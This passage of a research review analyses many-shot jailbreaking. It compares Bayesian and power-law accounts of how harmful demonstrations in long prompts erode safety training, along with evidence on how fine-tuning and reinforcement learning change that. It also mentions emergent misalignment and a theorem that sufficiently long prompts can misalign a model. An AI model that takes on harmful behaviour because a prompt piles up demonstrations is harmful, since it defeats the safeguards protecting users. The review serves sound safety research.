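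This result is weaker evidence for the theory behind the formula. Zhang and colleagues tested no rival formula, and they predicted success rates, which barely reflect the long tail of the NLL. The formula they tested is a logistic regression with sensible inputs, and it differs slightly from the theory's. In the theory, harmless demonstrations subtract evidence in proportion to their number, so the number of demonstrations multiplies the harmful share, whereas the fitted formula adds separate terms for the number of harmful demonstrations and their share.

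They also recorded the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different sets of demonstrations. They compressed the activations to fewer dimensions, fitted mixtures of one to four bell-shaped clusters, and compared the mixtures using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each parameter. Lower scores are better. Two clusters scored 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

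This shows that the activations fall into two broad groups, but not that the groups are a harmful and a safe mode, or that demonstrations shift weight between them by Bayes' rule. Because the researchers varied the demonstrations, any network that represents its input might produce separate clusters. The criterion would also have missed a modest third group. Going from three clusters to four raised the score by about 4,600, so the penalty for each extra cluster must be at least that large.

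### Why the fits cannot separate the laws

The candidate laws differ most in regions that the fits barely cover. The table compares two invented curves for the probability of "yes", both of which cross 50% at 30 shots. In one, the log-odds grow as 2·ln *n*, so after the crossover the NLL follows a power law with an exponent of 2. In the other, evidence accumulates with a discount exponent *d* of 0.75 from a prior of about one in 3,000, and the NLL eventually falls faster than any power law.

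| Shots (*n*) | Probability, power-law tail | Probability, discounted evidence | NLL, power-law tail | NLL, discounted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.053 | 0.030 |
| 1,024 | 0.9991 | 0.99999 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |

From 1 to 128 shots, a little over two orders of magnitude, the two curves' probabilities differ by at most 3 percentage points. That is less than the typical error of the fits to the personality questions, so we can't tell which curve is right from errors measured on probabilities. At 40 tokens per question and answer, the context windows Arora and colleagues used would hold only 100 to 200 demonstrations.

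The NLL separates the curves better, particularly at the two ends, but measurements are also least reliable there. At small *n*, a few questions on which "yes" is very unlikely can dominate the average. At large *n*, the NLL depends entirely on the fraction of a percent by which the probability of "yes" falls short of 1. Free parameters then hide much of the remaining difference between the curves, since *K* can flatten any curve at the right and *n*₀ can flatten it at the left.

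Power laws in other measurements have proved less stable than they looked. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Biroli found that the exponent of the apparent power law in the number of repeated attempts drifts as that number grows.

### Tests that could separate them

One obvious test is to use far more shots. At 1,024 shots the two NLLs in the table differ by a factor of about 70, and prompts of that length fit easily in a modern context window. But the offset *K* makes this test difficult. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian fits to the personality questions put the maximum probability of the demonstrated answer between 98.2% and 100%. If the maximum is 98.2%, the NLL cannot fall below 0.018, which is about twenty times the larger of the two values at 1,024 shots. A researcher would have to know this lower limit very precisely to see the curve above it.

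Changing the prior by a known amount would be a cleaner test, because the theories predict different shifts in the crossover. For example, if the crossover starts at 69 shots, the researcher could make the demonstrated behaviour ten times rarer, then a hundred times rarer.

| Theory | Original prior | Ten times rarer | A hundred times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modes, equal evidence per shot | 69 | 81 | 92 |
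| Two modes, discount exponent 0.5 | 69 | 94 | 123 |
| Learning a rate (Beta model) | 69 | about 700 | about 7,000 |

These differences are large and appear at the crossover, where probabilities are easy to measure. Small models trained on artificial text would suit the test, since the researcher decides how much of the text comes from each process. Arora and colleagues did part of this test with five equally common processes, and the priors they recovered were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be. That checks only one setting of the prior, though, and the theories' predictions differ when the prior changes. Activation steering also changes the prior, but Bigelow and colleagues had to estimate from the same curves how much each unit of steering changed the log-odds.

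The third test is to shuffle the demonstrations. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as independent, so a model whose predictions change with the order can't be doing exactly that calculation, whatever its curve looks like.

### Do models obey Bayes' rule?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Their test relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. Under mild conditions, a learner's probabilities for a sequence don't depend on its order if and only if the learner is equivalent to one that applies Bayes' rule to some hidden quantity.

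One consequence is the martingale property, which means that a learner can't change its prediction, on average, by consulting its own guesses. Take a learner that begins with every rate of "yes" equally likely and sees one "yes". By the rule of succession, it gives the next answer a 2/3 chance of being "yes". Now let it invent that answer before predicting the one after. With probability 2/3 it invents a "yes" and its prediction rises to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it invents a "no" and its prediction falls to 1/2. The average is

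2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

so the invented answer has taught it nothing. If the average does move, the learner is treating its own guesses as news.

Falck and colleagues gave six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, sequences of binary outcomes, numbers from a bell curve or made-up patient records. They had the models continue each sequence many times and compared the results with those of a reference Bayesian model. After 50 binary outcomes, most models stayed within the reference model's 95% range for the next 25 steps, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 steps, the models left that range more often. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

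Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain as quickly as a Bayesian learner would. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty about an unknown rate, measured as a squared error, shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

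Falck and colleagues' result rules out exact Bayesian inference on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the curve for harmful compliance. On coin-like data, the clearest violations came when models continued for 100 steps on their own output. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long continuation. In a prompt with 100 demonstrations, however, the user supplies every earlier answer and the model predicts just one. The tasks were also deliberately artificial.

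Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift. They acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it.

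#### What a violation costs

A model could break the rules of Bayesian inference and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) proposed treating sensitivity to the order of in-context examples as a matter of degree, measured in extra log-loss. They proved that the average extra loss from using one arbitrary order equals the extra loss that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over all orders, plus a penalty for not averaging, which is never negative.

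In two post-trained Qwen2.5 models, the extra loss per prediction after 256 observations was 0.011 to 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. This is small compared with the one bit of information in a fair coin flip. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequencies of past symbols, especially when there were few observations.

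But this method can't test the part of the curve in dispute. To avoid infinite losses, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of an even split between the options into each prediction before scoring. With two options, this caps every prediction at 99.5%, so the NLL can't fall below about 0.005. Anthropic's curves for the personality questionnaire fall to 0.001 or below. An extra loss of 0.01 is negligible when predicting a coin flip, but it is at least ten times the entire NLL at the end of those curves.

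#### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, argued that models start from bad priors but update them reasonably well. Every model they tested was biased towards heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model that the coin was biased made little difference to its predictions. Seeing three flips improved predictions markedly, but even a hundred did not bring them fully into line with the coin's bias.

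To study the updating, they showed models 100 flips of a coin whose chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. Plain Bayesian updating with a Beta prior fit the predictions only roughly. A version that multiplied all earlier evidence by a factor γ at each new flip fit much better. The best γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, and was 0.47 for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. At that value, the weighted evidence never adds up to more than about two flips.

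Unlike the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' model, a fixed γ limits the total evidence and also makes the learner forget its prior. If Llama's γ applied to the personality questions, starting from a Beta(1, 99) prior, the probability of "yes" would pass 50% at about 6 shots, compared with 98 without forgetting. The NLL would then fall by more than half with each additional shot, an exponential decay unlike Anthropic's straight lines.

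So the coin-flip value of γ probably does not carry over to demonstrations that all point the same way. This may be because the coin changed during the experiment, and a Bayesian learner who thought that possible would also give old flips less weight. Discounting old flips in that setting is consistent with Bayes' rule, although it makes order matter.

Larger models may update too strongly on evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips one at a time and found that their predictions usually moved in the right direction. Smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A learner that counted each observation more than once would behave like the larger models. Such overcounting might help explain why larger models need fewer demonstrations to take on a trait, but the comparison is limited because predicting coin flips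 doesn't involve the prior that post-training creates.

#### Inference or copying

A model could also produce a Bayesian-looking curve by copying. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If every demonstration ends in "yes", copying alone would predict another "yes".

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish Bayesian inference from copying. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a mixture of word sequences generated by walks on two networks, a 4×4 grid and a ring of 16 words. Each network determined which word could follow which. When the mixture was half grid and half ring, the model's activations contained both layouts, in separate directions. The researchers argued that copying individual steps should have produced a single blend.

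Kowalyshyn and colleagues then took the activations at the last word of a prompt about one network and inserted them into a prompt about the other. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the model's preference between networks. It also raised the probability of steps that the receiving prompt had never shown, which copying from that prompt can't explain. However, the effect on these steps appeared only in later layers, and a single steering direction affected them weakly. They concluded that copying and inference about structure work together.

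Their behavioural evidence is less convincing. They fitted a formula like Bigelow and colleagues' and found that the model started with a lower prior on the grid, which takes more bits to describe than the ring. They interpreted this as a penalty for complexity. But with only two networks, the penalty and a baseline are two numbers fitted to two priors, so any other difference between the grid and the ring could explain the result equally well.

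Half of Bigelow and colleagues' personality questions call for a "yes" and half for a "no", which rules out the simplest kind of copying. A model could still copy at a more abstract level, from earlier statements that resemble the current one.

*Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, reviews the dispute and suggests that Bayesian behaviour "need not hold uniformly across regimes". That fits these results, in which models come close to Bayesian predictions on short runs of simple data but depart from them on long continuations and after abrupt changes. None of the coin-flip studies tests the regime relevant to the curve, which is a long prompt with consistent demonstrations and a strong prior against them.

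### The effect of length alone

All of these accounts assume that demonstrations work through their content. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim and colleagues found that context length mattered more than the number of shots. Harmless examples weakened safeguards about as much as harmful ones, as did repetitive or meaningless text. The success rate sometimes fell as the context grew, then rose again near the longest contexts they tested.

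Evidence about behaviour doesn't explain this. In the two-mode model, text that is equally likely under both modes has a log-likelihood ratio ℓ of 0, so it doesn't change the posterior, however long it is. If a model is updating on evidence, a repeated demonstration should add less than a new one, and more demonstrations of the same kind should never make the harmful answer less likely.

The results with harmless examples are the easiest to reconcile with the theory. Kim and colleagues suggest that these examples create a general tendency to answer, and a Bayesian could describe them as evidence for a mode that answers everything. Dai and Patel's finding that harmless demonstrations push different models in different directions also supports this reading. The results with meaningless text are harder to reconcile. A more natural explanation is that long contexts may degrade the network's processing,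 including whatever produces refusals. Arora and colleagues discarded the ends of their context windows because they saw such degradation on harmless tasks too. A Bayesian could instead treat meaningless text as a sign of an unusual kind of document in which the assistant's habits don't apply, but a theory that can treat any text as evidence for anything predicts very little.

The study is a limited test of the curve because it measured success rates on 50 requests, not the NLL, and its prompts differed from Anthropic's in more than length. Length also can't explain the personality questionnaire results, where the harmful answer became nearly certain at around 128 shots. At 40 tokens per shot, that is about 5,000 tokens, far short of the lengths at which Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rise. For longer answers, in prompts of 100,000 tokens or more, length could explain part of what looks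 like accumulating evidence. Measuring the NLL as *n* varies, with neutral text added to keep the prompt length fixed, would show how much.

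## What post-training changes: the prior, the knowledge or the weight of evidence

Post-training makes "yes" rare on the personality questionnaire, and demonstrations make it common again. In the Bayesian law, training could make it rare in three ways. It could lower the prior π of the harmful mode. It could change the model's knowledge of the modes, meaning the probabilities *P*₊ and *P*₋ of "yes" under the harmful and safe modes. Or it could change κ, the weight of each demonstration, and with it the evidence per demonstration, ℓ = κ·ln(*P*₊/*P*₋).

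### The mark each change would leave

The table shows the effect of each change on its own in the worked example, where π is one in a million, ℓ is 0.2 and the safe mode's own "yes" is too rare to matter. The slope is the exponent α given by a straight line between 1 and 30 shots on log-log axes.

| Change made by training | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 30 shots | Slope (α) | Crossover | Highest probability of "yes" |
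|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 7.8 | 0.16 | 69 shots | about 100% |
| Prior cut a thousandfold | 20.5 | 14.7 | 0.10 | 104 | about 100% |
| Harmful mode says "yes" only half the time | 14.3 | 8.5 | 0.15 | 69 | 50% |
| Evidence per demonstration halved | 13.7 | 10.8 | 0.07 | 138 | about 100% |

Halving ℓ barely changes the intercept but more than halves the slope. Changing *P*₊ has little effect on this part of the curve but later produces an offset *K* of 0.69.

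Researchers tend to read the second row's pattern, a higher intercept with an unchanged exponent, as the sign of a lower prior, but in the two-mode model a lower prior also flattens the line. Thirty demonstrations still reduce the NLL by about 5.8, which is a smaller share of an initial NLL of 20.5 than of 13.6. To keep the slope at 0.16, they would have to reduce it by 8.7, so ℓ would have to rise by half. The usual reading does hold in the Beta model and in the account that averages over unlike questions, where a lower prior raises *C* and leaves α unchanged.

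For long answers the distinction is very small. If an NLL falls from 110 to 90 over 30 shots, α is 0.059. If training adds 20 to both figures, α becomes 0.049, and that difference would be hard to see in a plot without error bars.

### How the intercept relates to the prior

The intercept is a measurement, the NLL at one shot, whereas the prior belongs to a theory of where the measurement comes from. If the safe mode never says "yes", then

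NLL(1) ≈ −ln π − ln *P*₊ − ℓ

and each tenfold cut in the prior adds 2.3 to the intercept. If the safe mode says "yes" 0.1% of the time, its own answers fix the intercept at about 6.9 and the prior hardly shows.

The intercept can also rise without any change in the prior. Suppose training makes the safe mode's "yes" ten times rarer, which raises the intercept from 6.9 to 9.2. With κ fixed, each "yes" in the prompt is now stronger evidence that the safe mode isn't answering. In the worked example, ℓ rises from 0.2 to 0.27 and the crossover falls from 69 shots to 52. This would look like an improvement to someone who tracked only the intercept, even though the crossover now takes fewer shots.

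Wording makes up most of the NLL of long answers, so a change of style alone can raise the intercept, even if the model is just as willing to give a harmful answer in its own words.

### Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic wanted to know whether simply doing more of the usual training would help, so it fitted the power law at successive checkpoints. It did this on the insult test during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and on deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the NLL of harmful answers at few shots rose. The exponent did not fall. (The caption to the published plot has the intercept decreasing, but the text and the curves show it increasing, as it must if the harmful answer became less likely.)

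Reinforcement learning can also sharpen all of a model's predictions, making every unlikely answer even less likely, whether or not it is harmful. To check for this, Anthropic evaluated Claude 2.0 on the insult test at different temperatures. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. A temperature of 1.3 worked best, but it lowered the intercept by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it. So sharpening explains little of the shift, at least for that model and test.

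Anthropic then trained the model on prompts containing demonstrations. For supervised fine-tuning, it built a set of prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations, whose questions and answers could be harmless or harmful in every combination. The answer the model had to learn was always harmless. This training directly targeted the weight of evidence, because a run of harmful answers in these prompts carries no information about the next answer. A model that fully learned this would have an ℓ of zero.

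The researchers then tested the model on 1 to 30 shots. Over a run of more than a billion tokens, the intercept for harmful answers rose again and the exponent changed little. On harmless demonstrations the slope went to zero. This doesn't mean training had broken in-context learning, because the model had already learned from training what the harmless answers looked like, so examples of them added nothing.

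Targeted reinforcement learning gave the same result for harmful answers. Anthropic started from a version of Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper model, that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. It replaced the usual safety prompts with prompts of up to 10 shots, so that a second model that scores answers would penalise harmful replies. Varying the share of these prompts, up to half of the mix, did not change the result qualitatively.

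The NLL of the *harmless* answers also rose in this run, which affects how to interpret the intercept. Anthropic suggests that reinforcement learning had pulled the model's own style away from that of the stored answers. This seems right, since the training is unlikely to have made the model less willing to be harmless. The same drift must also affect the stored harmful answers, so some of the rise in their NLL does not reflect a lower prior.

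The insult test supports the same conclusion. Finished Claude 2.0 insults the user more than half the time from about 8 shots on, so from that point unwillingness can add at most 0.7 to the NLL. The curves for successive checkpoints lie between about 100 and 160, and because the exponent didn't change, they are still separated at the highest shot counts. If the last checkpoint behaved like the finished model, nearly all of that gap comes from wording.

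Anthropic also reports no significant change in the offset *K* during either kind of training. It concludes that none of its fine-tuning gave lasting protection, but leaves open the possibility that a qualitatively different method might.

#### What reward training would do in theory

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, set out a standard result that gives a different prediction from a change of prior. Reinforcement learning for assistants usually maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to λ times its reward, and rescales. Here λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. For a yes/no question this means

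log-odds of "yes" after training = log-odds before training − λ·Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward between "no" and "yes". The formula holds separately for every prompt, including one with 500 demonstrations in it.

Perfect reward training resembles lowering the prior, but it acts on the answer rather than the mode. Suppose the harmful mode says "yes" 95% of the time and training cuts the odds of "yes" a thousandfold. If the cut applies to the prior, enough demonstrations still bring the probability back to 95%. If it applies to the answer, the odds can never exceed 0.019, a probability of 1.9%, however long the prompt. Perfect reward training would therefore raise *K*.

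Real training gets near that optimum only on prompts like those it uses, and ordinary safety training uses very few with long runs of harmful answers. The network's behaviour on those prompts depends on how it generalises. The finished models in Anthropic's tests said "yes" nearly every time at around 128 shots, so whatever cut they had learned from short prompts did not carry over in full to long ones. The curves for long answers are less useful here, because an extra 7 in an NLL of 250 would be hard to see.

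### Fine-tuning on artificial text

With artificial text, a researcher knows what the modes are. Arora and colleagues pretrained their small models on equal amounts of text from five hidden Markov models, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. They then gave the models demonstrations from each of the five hidden Markov models, fitted the Bayesian law to the curves, and checked which of its parameters had changed.

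The prior changed little up to a certain amount of fine-tuning, then abruptly concentrated on the favoured process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point. The models' knowledge of the other four processes also declined, but after about the same amount of training at every model size. Arora and colleagues summarise the results as showing that small amounts of post-training strongly change the prior without changing task knowledge.

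(They also trained a second batch of models, giving each size the same number of steps instead of the same amount of computation. The smaller models in that batch lost their knowledge much faster, which made fine-tuning look more superficial in large models. The reason was that the small ones had never finished learning in the first place.)

The prior was harder to change in larger models. This would be bad news if it held at scale, because Anthropic found that larger models also respond faster to demonstrations. But the largest model tested here had 114 million weights, so it is very uncertain whether the result extends to much larger models.

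Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The preferred output came from the favoured process and the rejected one from any of the others. DPO disturbed more of the model's knowledge than fine-tuning had, and it even lowered the probability the model gave to correct output from the favoured process. This is a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, so a model can widen the gap while both probabilities fall.

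The fits got worse with more post-training. The Bayesian law's error, averaged over the five model sizes, rose from 0.054 after the smallest tabulated amount of DPO to 0.119 after the largest, and from 0.034 to 0.111 with supervised fine-tuning. After heavy fine-tuning, the four laws' errors agree to within 0.001. Because the formulas are so different, this probably means the curves have little shape left to fit, and many combinations of prior, knowledge and κ fit a flat or noisy curve equally well. The fitted parameters are therefore least trustworthy after heavy post-training, when a developer would most want to use them.

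### Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues then compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained version had a lower prior on harmful requests and on all three personality traits, but with enough demonstrations the posterior still rose close to its maximum. They took this as further evidence that post-training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

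Their own appendix complicates that. It lists the other fitted parameters, and nearly all of them differ between the two versions. (Each trait has two values of *P*₊, because the researchers modelled people with and without the trait together.)

| Test | κ, base | κ, post-trained | *P*₊, base | *P*₊, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
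| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the personality questions, κ fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its old value, which by itself would make each demonstration count for less. But ℓ also depends on how far apart the modes are, and in the base model even the harmful mode gave the demonstrated answer only about 60% of the time. The appendix doesn't list *P*₋, so we assume the rival mode is a mirror image that gives the answer with probability 1 − *P*₊. For psychopathy, ℓ is then about 0.08 in the base model and 0.27 in the post-trained one. On that assumption, each demonstration counts more than three times as much after post-training, which would help explain why the assistant takes on the trait so readily despite its lower prior.

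Arora and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that a compliant answer would begin with. On harmful requests, post-training cut the fitted maximum of this probability from 0.85 to 0.39. In power-law terms, the offset *K* rose from 0.16 to 0.94. I would treat the exact figures with caution, since the fitted law's typical error on this test was 19% of the average probability and the context window may have ended before the curve levelled off. Still, a shift in the prior alone can't lower the maximum.

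The comparison of the Base and Instruct models supports a weaker claim than the one originally drawn from it. Post-training lowered the prior, but demonstrations still worked. It also changed almost everything else that can be measured with the power law.

Other evidence about released models is just as hard to assign to a single parameter. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompts whose demonstrations draw out an ability the model already has from prompts that require it to override its expectations, for example to predict how one particular person will answer a survey. The paper compares base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. On tasks that required the model to override its expectations, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary ability tests, it raised accuracy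 in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that post-training creates very strong priors that demonstrations struggle to override. They left testing this to later work. Their prompts fitted in 1,024 tokens, and over so short a range a strong prior and a small ℓ have similar effects. Some of the damage may also be overconfidence. On one set of survey answers, post-training raised Gemma's average NLL from 1.50 to 4.10, while its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Llama's NLL on the same set rose only from 1.57 to 1.76. Anthropic's temperature control ruled out this kind of sharpening as the main cause in Claude 2.0, but that result may not hold for every model family.

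### Training on longer prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different answer from Anthropic's. They fine-tuned the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B in a single pass over about 4,000 examples. Those with insults had 8 to 65 shots, and those with harmful requests had 8 to 49. Both kinds ended in an appropriate reply, either a refusal or a polite answer. The rest of the training set was ordinary conversation, plus a few number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning.

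The table gives the slopes of their fitted lines after fine-tuning, apparently per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means that demonstrations still make the harmful answer more likely. The table also gives the share of replies to the longest prompts that two AI judges found inappropriate.

| Test | Slope after fine-tuning | Inappropriate replies, before | Inappropriate replies, after |
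|---|---|---|---|
| Insults (in training) | 0.001 | 96–97% | 0–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 (in training) | −0.011 | 44–46% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 (not in training) | 0.010 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 (not in training) | 0.002 | 21–22% | 4% |

Fine-tuning removed the slope on insults, where it had been −0.013, and on two sets of requests that the training examples did not come from. A slope remained on the set that they did come from. From it, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would reappear at about 256 shots, which would need four times the model's context window. On that test, then, fine-tuning raised the number of shots needed to get harmful answers, as it did in Anthropic's runs.

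A flat line is worth little if the model has stopped learning from its prompt. To check, the researchers gave it up to 64 examples of a parity task, in which it had to work out, without instructions, that a string of ones and zeros stood for a string of the words "odds" and "evens". The fine-tuned model did as well as the original, and it refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. The only drawback they found was in ordinary conversation, where judges shown both replies side by side usually preferred the original model's.

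### What could reconcile the results

The amount of training can't be the explanation. Four thousand examples of at most 8,192 tokens each come to no more than 33 million tokens, while Anthropic's longest supervised run used over a billion.

The tested range is a better candidate. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 for insults and 49 for requests, and tested on up to 48. Anthropic was therefore testing whether the training generalises to longer prompts, and Ackerman and Panickssery whether it works at lengths the model had trained on. The same model could resist at the trained lengths and still fail at longer ones. But the tested range can't be the whole explanation, because in Anthropic's runs the exponent seems not to have dropped within the trained range either. If the curve had been flat up to 10 shots and then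 fallen, one straight line would have fitted it badly.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the variety in their training examples, which presented the same behaviour in more than one way. They report that without this variety, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set.

There is also a Bayesian explanation, in which training creates a new mode. Suppose the model learns that a long run of harmful answers can be a trap, after which the assistant refuses. The harmful mode and the trap mode predict the same demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations can favour one over the other. If τ is the prior of the trap mode, the probability of "yes" in a long prompt approaches

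π/(π + τ)

and stays there. With π at one in a million and τ at one in ten thousand, demonstrations drag the model out of its safe mode as before, but "yes" never gets past 1%. If the trap mode takes over nearly all of the safe mode's prior, so that the assistant always expects to refuse whatever has come before, the NLL stays at 13.8 and the line is flat from the start.

In the three-way scheme, this is a change in knowledge. The measured slope would change as if ℓ had fallen, but the model would still learn normally from harmless demonstrations, as it did on the parity task. This would also help explain the positive slope in the table for the second set of requests, where more demonstrations made the harmful answer *less* likely. The two-mode model doesn't allow a positive slope, but it would make sense if the model has learned to predict a refusal after a long run of harmful answers.

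Anthropic's training may not have created the same mode because its prompts were too short. Claude 2.0 still refused nearly all harmful requests at 8 shots, so training at that length had little to correct. Llama was insulting the user 96% of the time at 48 shots, so training examples of that length corrected a mistake it would really have made. This is a guess, and the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the model, its size and the answers. A cleaner test would train three versions of one model on prompts of up to 10, 50 and 250 shots, then test each on up to a thousand, but nobody seems to have run it. The yes/no questionnaire would suit this test because its answers don't vary in wording.

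The amount of training also matters, though it affects the slope less directly. Dierking and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to train models to favour one side of a disagreement about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, and tracked the models' behaviour during training. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on almost every new question within a small fraction of the first pass over the data. Their ability to take the other side when told to declined more gradually.

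Dierking and colleagues then asked whether the models couldn't take the other side or wouldn't. They described one side and had the model pick the answer that expressed it. Most of the questions on which instructions failed were also ones on which the model could no longer recognise the right answer. In the terms used here, the prior moved first and the knowledge went later, which is also the order that Arora and colleagues found with artificial text. Training only on recognition brought back much of the lost ability while mostly leaving the default as it was, so the knowledge can't have been wholly erased. (They steered the models with an instruction, not with demonstrations, and their values were ones on which reasonable people differ. Whether long prompts would have overcome the trained side is an open question.)

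### Post-training as the selection of a character

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects one of the characters a base model can simulate. This amounts to a claim about the prior. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of personas that would have given the trained answer and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution over personas, which the prompt continues to update. Marks and colleagues attribute harmful compliance after many demonstrations to "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

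On this view, post-training sets π, the prior with which the prompt begins in the Bayesian law, while the personas, with their *P*₊ and *P*₋, come from pretraining. The intercept should therefore rise, ℓ should stay the same and demonstrations should still work, which is roughly what Anthropic saw. Ackerman and Panickssery's result is harder to explain this way. Characters who behave terribly forty times in a row and then politely decline are rare in fiction and even rarer in real life, so post-training probably had to build this one. Marks and colleagues allow for some building, since they accept that post-training can also refine a persona and teach new abilities, such as the syntax for using tools. But the more they allow post-training to build, the less their theory predicts about the curve.

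Evidence from model activations supports selection, at least for one kind of training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data share. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without the fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. So the bad character was already there, and fine-tuning gave it more weight. Safety training pushes the model the other way, though, and this experiment doesn't show that refusing works the same way.

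*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) presents the rival view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, the assistant has no separate harmful character with a single prior π. Each fragment would say "yes" to some unpleasant statements and not to others, and each would have its own weight and respond to demonstrations at its own rate. The average over questions could then fall slowly even if every fragment switched abruptly.

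The two-mode model needs a harmful character whose answers are predictable enough to have a fixed *P*₊. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a persona brought out by fine-tuning will be, or whether that persona accounts for all of the model's behaviour. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B looks coherent enough on the questionnaire, where its fitted *P*₊ is 0.98 or higher on all three traits. On harmful requests its fitted *P*₊ is 0.39, so the harmful mode there, if it is one character at all, doesn't reliably do what the demonstrations show.

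## Whether enough demonstrations must always overcome safety training

If post-training lowers the weight of a harmful mode without removing it, the arithmetic of log-odds suggests that enough demonstrations will bring it back. Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved a version of this in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Wolf and colleagues wrote that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt", omitting the theorem's conditions, any of which could fail for a real model.

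### The theorem

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. With *H* for the harmful component of the model and *S* for the safe one, the probability of a whole text is

P(text) = π·*H*(text) + (1−π)·*S*(text)

The prior π must be above zero, and the harmful component *H* must score no higher than some negative number *B*, whatever prompt comes before it. The components must also be distinguishable. When *H* adds a sentence to a text it has produced, the evidence from that sentence is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under *H* to its probability under *S*. Averaged over texts, this evidence must exceed the same positive number at every text length, and that number plays the part of ℓ.

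Under these conditions, for any margin ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's score below *B* + ε. Its length in sentences need be no more than

*n* = [ln(1/π) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / ℓ

The unit doesn't have to be a sentence, so it can be a yes/no demonstration. With a prior of one in a million, ℓ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about 88 demonstrations. Cutting the prior to one in a billion raises this to about 122, an increase of about 35, which matches the crossover formula. Both totals are upper limits, so a shorter prompt may work.

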